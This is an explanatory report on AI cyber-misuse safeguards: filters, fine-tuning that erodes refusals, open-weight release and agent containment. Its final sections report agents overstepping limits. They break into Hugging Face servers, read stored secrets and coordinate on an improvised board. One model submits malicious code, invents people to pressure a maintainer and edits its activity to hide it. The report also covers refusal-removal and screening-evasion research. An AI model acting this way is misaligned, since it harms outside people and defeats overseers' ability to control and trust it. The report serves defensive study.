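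Giving a model access to company data can make an innocent question dangerous. For example, an employee might ask an assistant which of the company's servers still run an old version of some software. A public chatbot doesn't have that information, but an assistant connected to the company's inventory can produce a list of targets for anyone who has taken over the employee's account. A classifier trained to recognise exploits would not flag the answer, because it is only a list of server names. The deployer has to prevent this by limiting the assistant to records that the employee is allowed to see.

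Deployers can also add their own filters. The Frontier Model Forum describes several freely available ones, including Meta's Llama Guard, which lets deployers customise its categories of harm, and Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in several sizes. A small filter takes little compute to run on every message, but a larger one will usually catch more.

The label "safety filter" can mislead deployers about what a tool protects against. Meta's CodeShield, for example, scans model-written code for insecure patterns such as weak encryption. This helps a company avoid shipping vulnerable software, but CodeShield isn't designed to stop someone from asking for an exploit, and a well-written exploit may contain no insecure code. A company worried about misuse would need a different safeguard.

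A deployer may also be able to reduce monitoring. For example, Microsoft lets its managed customers apply to modify abuse monitoring in Foundry. But a deployer's own permissions don't necessarily extend to its users. OpenAI doesn't let a company with Trusted Access in a managed workspace pass that access on to customers or other third parties, because the approval covers only the company's own staff and workflows.

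A developer's published safety results are an unreliable guide to a finished product, because the deployer may have changed the instructions, tools and filters the developer tested the model with. Someone has to test the product as users will receive it, with both harmful and legitimate requests.

### How fine-tuning works

A system prompt changes what the model reads. Fine-tuning changes its weights, so it can alter the safeguards stored in them.

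The deployer starts by collecting examples, each with an input and the answer it wants. For malware analysis, the input might be a piece of code and the answer an expert's explanation of what the code does. During training, the model estimates how probable the wanted answer is, one token at a time. A formula turns this into a loss, which measures how far the model is from giving that answer:

loss = −log *p*,

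where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 if *p* is 0.9. The training program then calculates how each weight affects the loss and changes the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − *η* × *g*,

where *g* is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole dataset, often several times. To save money, many deployers freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones.

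The fine-tuning loss depends only on the examples in the dataset. If none of them shows the model refusing a dangerous request, the loss doesn't reward it for continuing to refuse. Training that improves the model's code explanations may also weaken its refusals, and the loss will keep falling even if that happens.

A deployer can fine-tune a model through the developer's service or by downloading the weights, and the developer can apply far more safeguards in the first case. If the deployer uses the service, it uploads a dataset, and the developer trains the model and keeps it on its own servers. The developer can then inspect the data, test the tuned model, run classifiers around it and delete it. If the deployer downloads the weights and trains the model itself, the developer never sees the data or the tuned model, so it can do none of these things.

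Customers give up some privacy when they fine-tune through the developer's service. OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention for fine-tuning jobs. It keeps abuse logs for 30 days and stored job data until the customer deletes it. Even a company whose contract keeps all its ordinary prompts out of OpenAI's logs must let OpenAI hold its training examples if it wants to fine-tune, and those examples may be its most sensitive data.

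### What the experiments found

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) is the best-known early warning that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20, and the model then answered a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less. Later experiments have found the same weakness in newer models.

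The most relevant of these for a security company is *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), in which ElZemity, Arief and Li built a dataset of 54,928 instructions and answers about subjects such as malware analysis, phishing simulations and newly discovered vulnerabilities. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models on it, and every model became less resistant to every kind of attack they tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, fell from 0.95 to 0.15, the steepest drop they cite. The tuned models also became good at the subject, answering up to 92.5% of questions correctly on a test of security knowledge.

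*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025), by the same researchers, repeated the work with a different testing tool. Mistral 7B failed 9.1% of prompt-injection tests before tuning and 68.7% afterwards. The researchers then rewrote the training examples so that the answers included safety precautions and ethical considerations. Models tuned on the rewritten data kept much more of their resistance and were still useful for technical work. This suggests that much of the damage comes from how the examples are written rather than from their subject.

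An experiment with a larger model supports that reading. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The researchers then tuned a model on equally insecure answers to users who had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not show the same change on unrelated questions. Their follow-up in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports alarming answers up to 50% of the time for some models.

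The model tuned on insecure code still refused many openly harmful requests, so a deployer that tested only refusals could have concluded that the tuning had caused no serious problems.

Deliberate attacks have also become easier. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed the refusals from 15 open-weight models using only one harmful training prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 93% of a varied set of harmful requests after the attack, up from 13%, and the models kept most of their general ability. The attack requires control over the training method, so a hosted service that accepts only datasets might not allow it.

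None of these experiments used a model as strong as Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Refusals in larger models may weaken by more or by less, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to them. But refusals have weakened in models from several developers, with several kinds of data, so a deployer should expect some weakening until its own tests show otherwise.

### Which safeguards survive

**Refusals** are the safeguard most vulnerable to fine-tuning, because they are stored in the weights that fine-tuning changes. A deployer can weaken them by accident, and developers sometimes do so on purpose, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

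**External classifiers** stay in place on a hosted model, since they are separate programs. AWS, for instance, may run its abuse classifiers on models that customers have tuned in Bedrock. But fine-tuning may make the model's answers unlike those the classifiers were trained on. A general model usually surrounds an exploit with explanations and warnings, which help an output classifier recognise it. If a firm tunes the model to reply in terse notes with the firm's own abbreviations, the classifier has fewer of these cues. Input classifiers are less affected, because users will mostly type the same requests as before.

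**Probes** may lose accuracy without anyone noticing, as they can after any update to the weights. The Forum says retraining a probe is often relatively quick. But only the developer can retrain one on a hosted model, and a developer with thousands of customers would need to check each tuned model separately.

**The capability assessment** can also go out of date. If a deployer trains a model on 50,000 expert solutions to hacking problems, the developer has assessed a weaker model than the one in use. The tuned version might cross a capability threshold that the original stayed below. Most business tuning won't have this effect, since training on insurance letters, for example, is unlikely to make a model better at hacking. The risk rises as the training data gets closer to the skills the threshold covers.

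Identity checks, account limits and logs don't depend on the model's weights, so fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. They matter more when tuning weakens the model's refusals, but only if the tuned model stays on a platform that has them.

### Controls on fine-tuning

A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can screen each dataset before training. The Frontier Model Forum describes systems that remove harmful examples, send borderline ones to a human reviewer or reject the whole dataset. Screening should stop a careless attacker who uploads harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

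Screening training data is much harder when the customer is a legitimate security company. The hypothetical classifier in the earlier example flagged 90% of legitimate requests that resemble an attack and 0.1% of the rest. If 80% of a firm's 20,000 training examples resemble an attack, it would flag about 14,400 of them. A reviewer spending one minute on each would need 240 hours, or six working weeks. The developer would have to relax the screen for this customer, and the relaxed screen would miss more of the examples that a malicious customer might hide.

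Skilled attackers can also avoid screening. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built training sets of individually harmless examples. A model tuned on such data through OpenAI's service answered harmful multiple-choice questions in a form that also looked harmless. The attack evaded an additional monitor that the researchers had designed, which had caught other attacks. Screening examples one at a time cannot reliably stop this, for much the same reason that single-request classifiers miss an attack split into parts.

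Tests before and after tuning avoid that difficulty, because they measure the model rather than the data. The tester gives both versions the same harmful and harmless requests and compares the results. The Forum recommends looking for suspicious gains in ability as well as for weaker safety. If a tuned model refuses all of 300 harmful requests, it could still comply with about 1% of such requests in general, because a model with that rate would pass the test one time in 20. That rate may be far too high for a busy service, which would then need a larger test. A model that an attacker has trained to misbehave only in response to a secret phrase can also pass every test that leaves out the phrase.

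The remaining control is to limit who may fine-tune the model. A developer can offer tuning only to customers it has vetted, or restrict tuning on sensitive subjects to certain access tiers. This helps against attackers who can evade dataset screening, since the developer doesn't have to recognise a bad dataset. It does little about accidents, because a trustworthy company can still weaken its model's refusals unintentionally. A sensible developer would therefore vet customers to deter attackers and test tuned models to catch accidents, with dataset screening as an easy first check for both.

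### A security firm tunes a model for malware analysis

Suppose a security firm with 60 analysts wants a model to read suspicious programs and explain what they do. It has 20,000 old reports, each pairing a piece of malware with an analyst's explanation. The firm and figures are invented.

The firm's first decision is whether to tune the model at all. If the main problem is that a public model refuses to discuss malware, an access tier is a better solution. Anthropic's Defense Access, for example, covers malware analysis without changing the model's weights. If the answers are correct but badly organised, a system prompt with a few sample reports may be enough. Tuning is worth the effort if the model's analysis of the malware is often wrong.

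The firm finds that it does, and prepares the data. It removes customers' names and passwords, along with any report that contains enough code to rebuild the malware. The GPT-4o experiment suggests that the stated purpose of a task affects what a model learns from it, so every example begins with a request from an analyst who needs to contain an infection. The firm also adds 1,000 examples of refusals, such as refusing to change a malware sample so that antivirus software will miss it.

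The firm uses the developer's tuning service and runs the same tests on both versions.

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Explains new malware samples correctly | 58% | 81% |
| Complies with requests to write or improve malware | 2% | 17% |
| Complies with harmful requests on unrelated subjects | 1% | 2% |
| Obeys instructions hidden inside a malware sample | 4% | 21% |
| Writes a working exploit, with safeguards off | 22% | 24% |
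| Finds flaws in compiled programs, with safeguards off | 15% | 33% |

The tuning worked, but the model's refusals have weakened despite the added examples. How much this matters depends on the developer's output classifier. If it still catches 95% of harmful answers, 0.85% of malicious requests will succeed, compared with 0.1% before. If the firm's terse report style has reduced the catch rate to 80%, 3.4% will succeed. The firm can't tell from the developer's published results which catch rate applies, so it has to run the tuned model's answers through the real classifier and measure how many harmful ones it catches.

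The fourth row is a bigger concern for the firm than for most deployers, because criminals write the programs that its model reads. One of them could include a line of text instructing the model to report the file as harmless, so a fivefold rise in how often the model follows such text directly threatens the firm's customers. The firm should keep a conventional malware scanner as a second check and not let the model close a case by itself.

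The last two rows test whether the developer's capability assessment still applies. The model's exploit-writing has barely changed, but it has become much better at finding flaws in compiled programs, presumably because malware usually arrives in compiled form and the model learned to read it from the reports. This improvement was unintended, and a test limited to malware would have missed it. Attackers often have only the compiled version of a product, so the firm should report the result to the developer, which can then decide whether the tuned model needs stronger protection.

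The firm can reasonably give this model to its own analysts, because they are known employees whose sessions it logs and most of them could write malware without help. It shouldn't sell the same model to the public as an online malware checker until it has restored the refusals with more or better examples, rerun all six tests and attached an identifier to each customer's requests.

If the firm had tuned downloaded weights on its own servers, there would be no developer's classifier behind the 17%. The firm would have to install its own filter, test it on the tuned model's answers and appoint someone outside the analysis team to check the logs. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the base model or added training data. If it added tools or a new group of users, it would need a shorter retest covering whatever people could now do that the first users could not.

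## Models whose weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its safeguards, because anyone can download the weights and run them without a filter. A firm that fine-tunes the downloaded weights has to supply its own filter.

### What the developer loses

A developer publishes a model by uploading its weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, where anyone can copy them. The developer can't read or block requests to a private copy, or suspend its user. It can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using it. Taking the files down achieves little because, as AISI points out, people can share their copies and run them where nobody can monitor their use.

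After the Fable 5 bypass in June 2026, Anthropic could suspend the model and add a new classifier. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have suspended anyone's copy, and an attacker would not have installed the classifier. A bypass for an open-weight model keeps working on that version as long as anyone has a copy.

Some families of safeguard survive release better than others.

| Family | What remains after release |
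|---|---|
| Capability limitation | A missing skill stays missing until someone trains it back in or supplies the knowledge in a prompt |
| Behavioural alignment | The model keeps refusing until someone trains the refusals out |
| Detection and intervention | The developer has none. Whoever runs the model can add classifiers, probes and logs |
| Access control | The developer has only its licence terms, which a criminal will ignore. Whoever offers the model as a service can check its own customers |
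| Ecosystem measures | All of them, because they protect the targets and don't depend on the model |

A developer can also delay publishing the weights. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, while Moonshot could still have changed its plans, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skill. But the eleven days between hosted release and planned publication are too few for most organisations to fix much, and testers who can only send requests to a hosted model can't find out what it could do after an attacker fine-tuned it.

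### Running a model for others and holding a copy

A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can restrict how customers use it, because the model runs on the company's servers. The company can put classifiers around the model, keep logs, check identities and close accounts. It can also train its own probes, which a company that rents a closed model usually can't do.

A company that hosts a model with public weights can filter its service to reduce misuse, but anyone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without any such checks. A developer therefore shouldn't count filters that responsible hosts might add as a safeguard on the model itself.

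These filters may still cover a large share of users, because the strongest open models are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article on its successor. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would fill about 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own such equipment, so most who want to use the model will go through a host, where a careless novice may meet a filter. An organised group can look for a host with no filter, or rent the machines and run the model itself. The rental company can tell that its hardware is busy but normally doesn't see the prompts.

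### OpenAI's worst-case test

Since attackers can modify an open-weight model, testing only the released version can badly understate the risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of changes a malicious person could make. OpenAI therefore made malicious versions of the larger model before releasing both in August 2025.

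*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect suitable training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best internal training methods, so they were probably better equipped than most real attackers.

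The researchers first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

To make the model better at hacking, they then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in subjects such as cryptography, web applications and reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program functions). The model had a command line with standard attack tools and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept a set of professional-level challenges out of the training data for use in the final test, along with five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

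The training made little difference. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, which could have been chance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, the only comparison model in the cyber tests. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the tuned model did not reach the High level for hacking, and the result contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

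The training helped so little partly because the original model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. The tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

Repeated attempts were another way to improve the model's results. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

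The study has several limits. The training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was simple, and better tools might have raised the scores. On cyber tasks, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3. Because o3 refused just 0.7% of those tasks, an attacker with an OpenAI account could already get better help than gpt-oss offered, but OpenAI could monitor that account and close it. For an attacker who wanted to avoid this, the relevant comparison was with other open-weight models, and the study made that comparison for biology but not for hacking.

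### How far open models have come

Newer open models are much less limited by the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, and 28.5 for the leading US models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 also solved tasks on a test of long attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

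Kimi K3 was still weak at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, CAISI and AISI tested whether models could achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 on the networks where Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5. AISI didn't have to modify the model or use a bypass. In 2025, OpenAI was mainly concerned about what an attacker might turn gpt-oss into by training it further, but testers can find serious hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro as published.

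Most estimates put open models four to seven months behind closed ones. Barry bases his estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, on an Epoch AI index. The last lag in the table comes from the models' release dates.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
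| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July. Even with a steady gap, open models keep getting more dangerous because closed models are improving quickly. Open models may not match the newest closed ones, such as the Astra models that solved Zero Energy, on the same schedule.

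### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which would make publishing weights much safer. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and measures how much the copy has learned. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats this with many simulated attacks while also training the model on ordinary work to keep it useful.

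In one simple version, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*L*<sub>ordinary</sub>(*θ*) − *λ* × *L*<sub>harmful</sub>(*A*(*θ*)).

Here *A*(*θ*) is the weights after the simulated attack, each *L* is the loss on that kind of task, and *λ* sets how much importance the developer gives to resistance. A high loss on harmful tasks after the attack means the attacker has gained little.

The developer can only simulate some of the possible attacks. A real attacker may use other data, a different training method or far more computing power. Attacks can also require very little training data. Microsoft's researchers removed refusals with a single training prompt.

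Hacking poses a further difficulty because exploit-writing and debugging draw on much the same skill. A developer that makes exploit-writing hard for a model to learn will probably also make the model worse at debugging.

Filtering the training data could also make a model harder to misuse after release, but the benefit depends on how thoroughly the developer filters. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

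According to Maier, Moonshot's launch announcement for Kimi K3.1 Pro describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. In AISI's tests, the published model could still carry out long attacks on simulated networks, possibly because those depend less on writing new exploits. Someone could also try to restore that ability with further training, so Moonshot's safeguard needs the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

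Wallace and colleagues say the field will probably need to develop tamper-resistant methods, but they don't present them as a protection for gpt-oss. A year later, AISI judged that no current approach to open-weight models guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. A developer can reasonably use tamper resistance to make misuse harder, but it shouldn't publish a dangerous model assuming the safeguard will hold.

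### How attackers use open models now

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs intended for authorised testing that direct a model through an attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine these frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. The agency named Artex as the framework receiving the most attention. Artex was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

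The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks. The attackers' advantages were speed, persistence and low cost. They could quickly try everything a target had exposed to the internet, but this also made the attacks noisy and easy to detect. The agency thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, but it warns that later frameworks may be stealthier.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) includes a similar account from Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui described the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek's as easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and ask again, which is how AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated requests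 could alert the provider of a hosted service, but nobody else will notice them on a private machine.

In one case, an attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw.

This evidence shows that open models are part of real attacks, but it doesn't show how many would have failed without them. The NCSC's figures aren't broken down by model, and the illegal resellers show that closed models contribute too. If open models disappeared, some attackers would move to stolen accounts for closed models, where the developer would have a chance of catching them.

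### The dispute over releasing weights

Opponents of releasing the weights of the most capable models emphasise that the decision is permanent. A company that misjudges a model's risks can withdraw it if it is hosted, but can only warn people once the weights are public. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the consequences could be severe if abilities like the model's spread to people who would not use them safely. The podcaster Rob Wiblin predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

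Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need models they control. Defenders can run an open model on confidential data without sending anything to a provider, adapt it to their own systems and keep using it indefinitely, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it. Hugging Face relied on an open model when its systems were broken into. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's internals, as AISI does in some of its safety research.

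The supporters' other main argument is that one more release adds little risk where an equivalent model is already available. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends his earlier view that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected existing trends to accelerate, causing more incidents, but he did not expect the level of risk to change suddenly. In his view, GLM-5.3 had since reached the ability that caused the alarm, and more than a month after its weights were released there was little public evidence of a great change.

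Lambert was less confident by the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures. He also discusses an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. He regards the exploit as serious but points out that an attacker still has to get people to visit the site. The rise described in the NCSC's report, which came out a few weeks later, makes it harder to claim that little has changed, but the attackers' reliance on old weaknesses fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration.

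In judging whether a new release adds risk, an existing model counts as an equivalent only if attackers can use it. Mythos 5 didn't make the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro harmless, because vetted defenders could use Mythos 5 and ordinary criminals could not. The argument that an equivalent already exists is much stronger for a new model that merely equals Kimi K3.1 Pro, since attackers can already download that. Even then, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, can make open models dangerous without any single release looking decisive.

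Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls fail once an ability becomes widely available. Attackers can download an open model, use a leaked one or build their own. The model doesn't need to be very skilled, because an attacker can profit despite many failed attempts if each one is cheap enough. Small organisations that weren't worth an expert's time therefore become worthwhile targets. If a successful attack on a real company cost anything like the $42 in AISI's simulations, very few victims would have too little money to be worth attacking.

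Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders must develop strong attacking agents themselves, so that they can predict attacks and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. They would confine these agents to monitored test networks rather than make them available to everyone, and use the results to train separate agents that only defend. Their argument therefore supports giving defenders better tools more than it supports publishing every model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise advises organisations to prepare, because open models are already extremely useful in attacks.

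The reply is that a temporary restriction can still give defenders a head start, which AISI describes as preparation time. If defenders fix a share *r* of the remaining weaknesses each month, the share they have fixed after *t* months is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

With a five-month lag, defenders who fix 20% of the remaining weaknesses each month will have fixed 67% of them before an open model catches up, while defenders who fix 3% a month will have fixed only 14%. These rates are invented, but they show that the value of a delay depends heavily on how quickly people install patches.

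Some evidence suggests that defenders have used the time. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November, the NCSC had observed a marked rise in attacks, mostly against weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed. The extra months help companies that install their updates much more than companies that have ignored the same warning for years.

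A developer can't create this delay alone if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. When its model is well ahead of every open alternative, though, withholding the weights keeps an ability from people who can't get it elsewhere. In the meantime, the developer can offer the model on its own servers. Defenders who need private copies lose several months of access to the best model. But the developer can publish the weights once the patches are out or a rival has released an equivalent, whereas it can't undo publishing them too early.

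## Agents that can use tools and networks

Withholding a model's weights keeps the model from outsiders who would misuse it, but doesn't stop an agent from causing damage while carrying out a legitimate task for an authorised user. A misuse filter is also poorly suited to this case, because it is designed to detect signs of harmful intent and the user has no such intent.

### From describing a scan to running one

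A port scan sends messages to many addresses on a network to find which services respond. If an employee asks a chatbot how to scan the company's servers, the chatbot writes some commands, and the employee picks the addresses, runs the scan and decides what to do about the results. An agent with a command line can do all of this itself, and if the scan finds a promising target, it may then try a password or an exploit. If the employee types the same request in both cases, an input classifier would give it the same score.

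The danger from an agent often depends on something the request doesn't mention, such as who owns the machine the agent is about to connect to. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The model found a real company with a similar name, recognised it was real and assumed the exercise covered it. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A filter on the request could have prevented this only by blocking the whole exercise.

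Filters that check the agent's actions work better. Fable 5's cyber classifiers were not running during that exercise, but Anthropic found that they would have blocked this incident and two similar ones. But they are meant to block exploit development and penetration testing, so they would probably also have stopped the legitimate part of the exercise. Relaxing them, as a permissive access tier does, would let the agent attack a stranger's server as well as the client's.

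### Limits on what the agent can do

**Restricted tools and credentials** limit the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that an agent that can only read a database can be deployed far more widely than one that can also change it. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like ordinary work but told it to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had typed the instruction, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped this, either by keeping the credentials out of its reach or by blocking the outgoing connection.

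The drawback of read-only access is that an agent can diagnose a corrupted record but someone else has to repair it. Staff also have to update the permissions whenever the agent's job changes.

**Isolation** restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. Claude's chat app runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where it can do very little damage but can't work directly on the user's files. Claude Cowork, a product for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the user's real one) that can reach only the folders the user selects. In the first version, the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. The isolation also shut out customers' own security software. Their security teams can collect logs afterwards but can't watch the agent live in the usual way.

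Even a well-isolated agent can learn a lot from what is in its sandbox. When AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox with almost no network access, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. For security work, the larger drawback of isolation is that an agent can find a flaw in a company's source code but can't check whether the company's live server has it.

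**Human approval** works best for a few consequential steps, such as deleting data or contacting a new outside system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission before every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work freely, which cut the prompts by 84%. Approval also requires a user who understands the request, and many office workers can't judge a command that deletes files as a programmer usually can.

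Anthropic has since begun using auto mode for some approvals. It checks the agent's actions automatically and catches about 83% of those that go beyond what the user wanted. If a company's agents attempted 100 such actions a day, about 17 would still go through. That may be acceptable for edits that someone can undo, but a company should have a person approve anything that could destroy its backups, even though the agent will sometimes have to wait overnight for an answer.

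Action logs and a way to stop the agent limit how long a mistake can continue. The logs must be stored where the agent can't edit them, and someone must have the authority to stop a run without first getting approval. Stopping a run can also do harm. A false alarm can waste days of computing, and an agent stopped while moving a database may leave the records split between the old location and the new one.

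### What didn't fit at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a hacking test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

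The agents discussed them on a message board they had improvised on a server shared by many sandboxes. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board in one week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

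OpenAI's safeguards were unsuitable because this was an internal evaluation, and the company had built its strongest protections around products for customers. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the misuse classifiers, but the evaluation also ran without the instructions and controls that keep agents on task in its products. In a later test, using ChatGPT's software and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

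OpenAI also did not run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, although it already used them on many training runs. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

The shared server also weakened any protection from the agents' own caution. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Approvals therefore need to come through a channel that other agents can't write to. People also missed chances to step in. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage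 in early July did not know how significant the messages were. They had the server rebuilt, and the evaluations resumed.

### What didn't fit at the UK institute

AISI's incident began later the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access open so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

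In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's sandbox kept the agents separate from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But it did not protect people on the internet, because AISI had left the agents' internet connection open and had not limited whom they could contact. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation live. A general security alert revealed the activity on 28 July, three days after it started, and staff stopped every run within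 about an hour.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because they also did so in runs with correct instructions.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own in old test records, three of them after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

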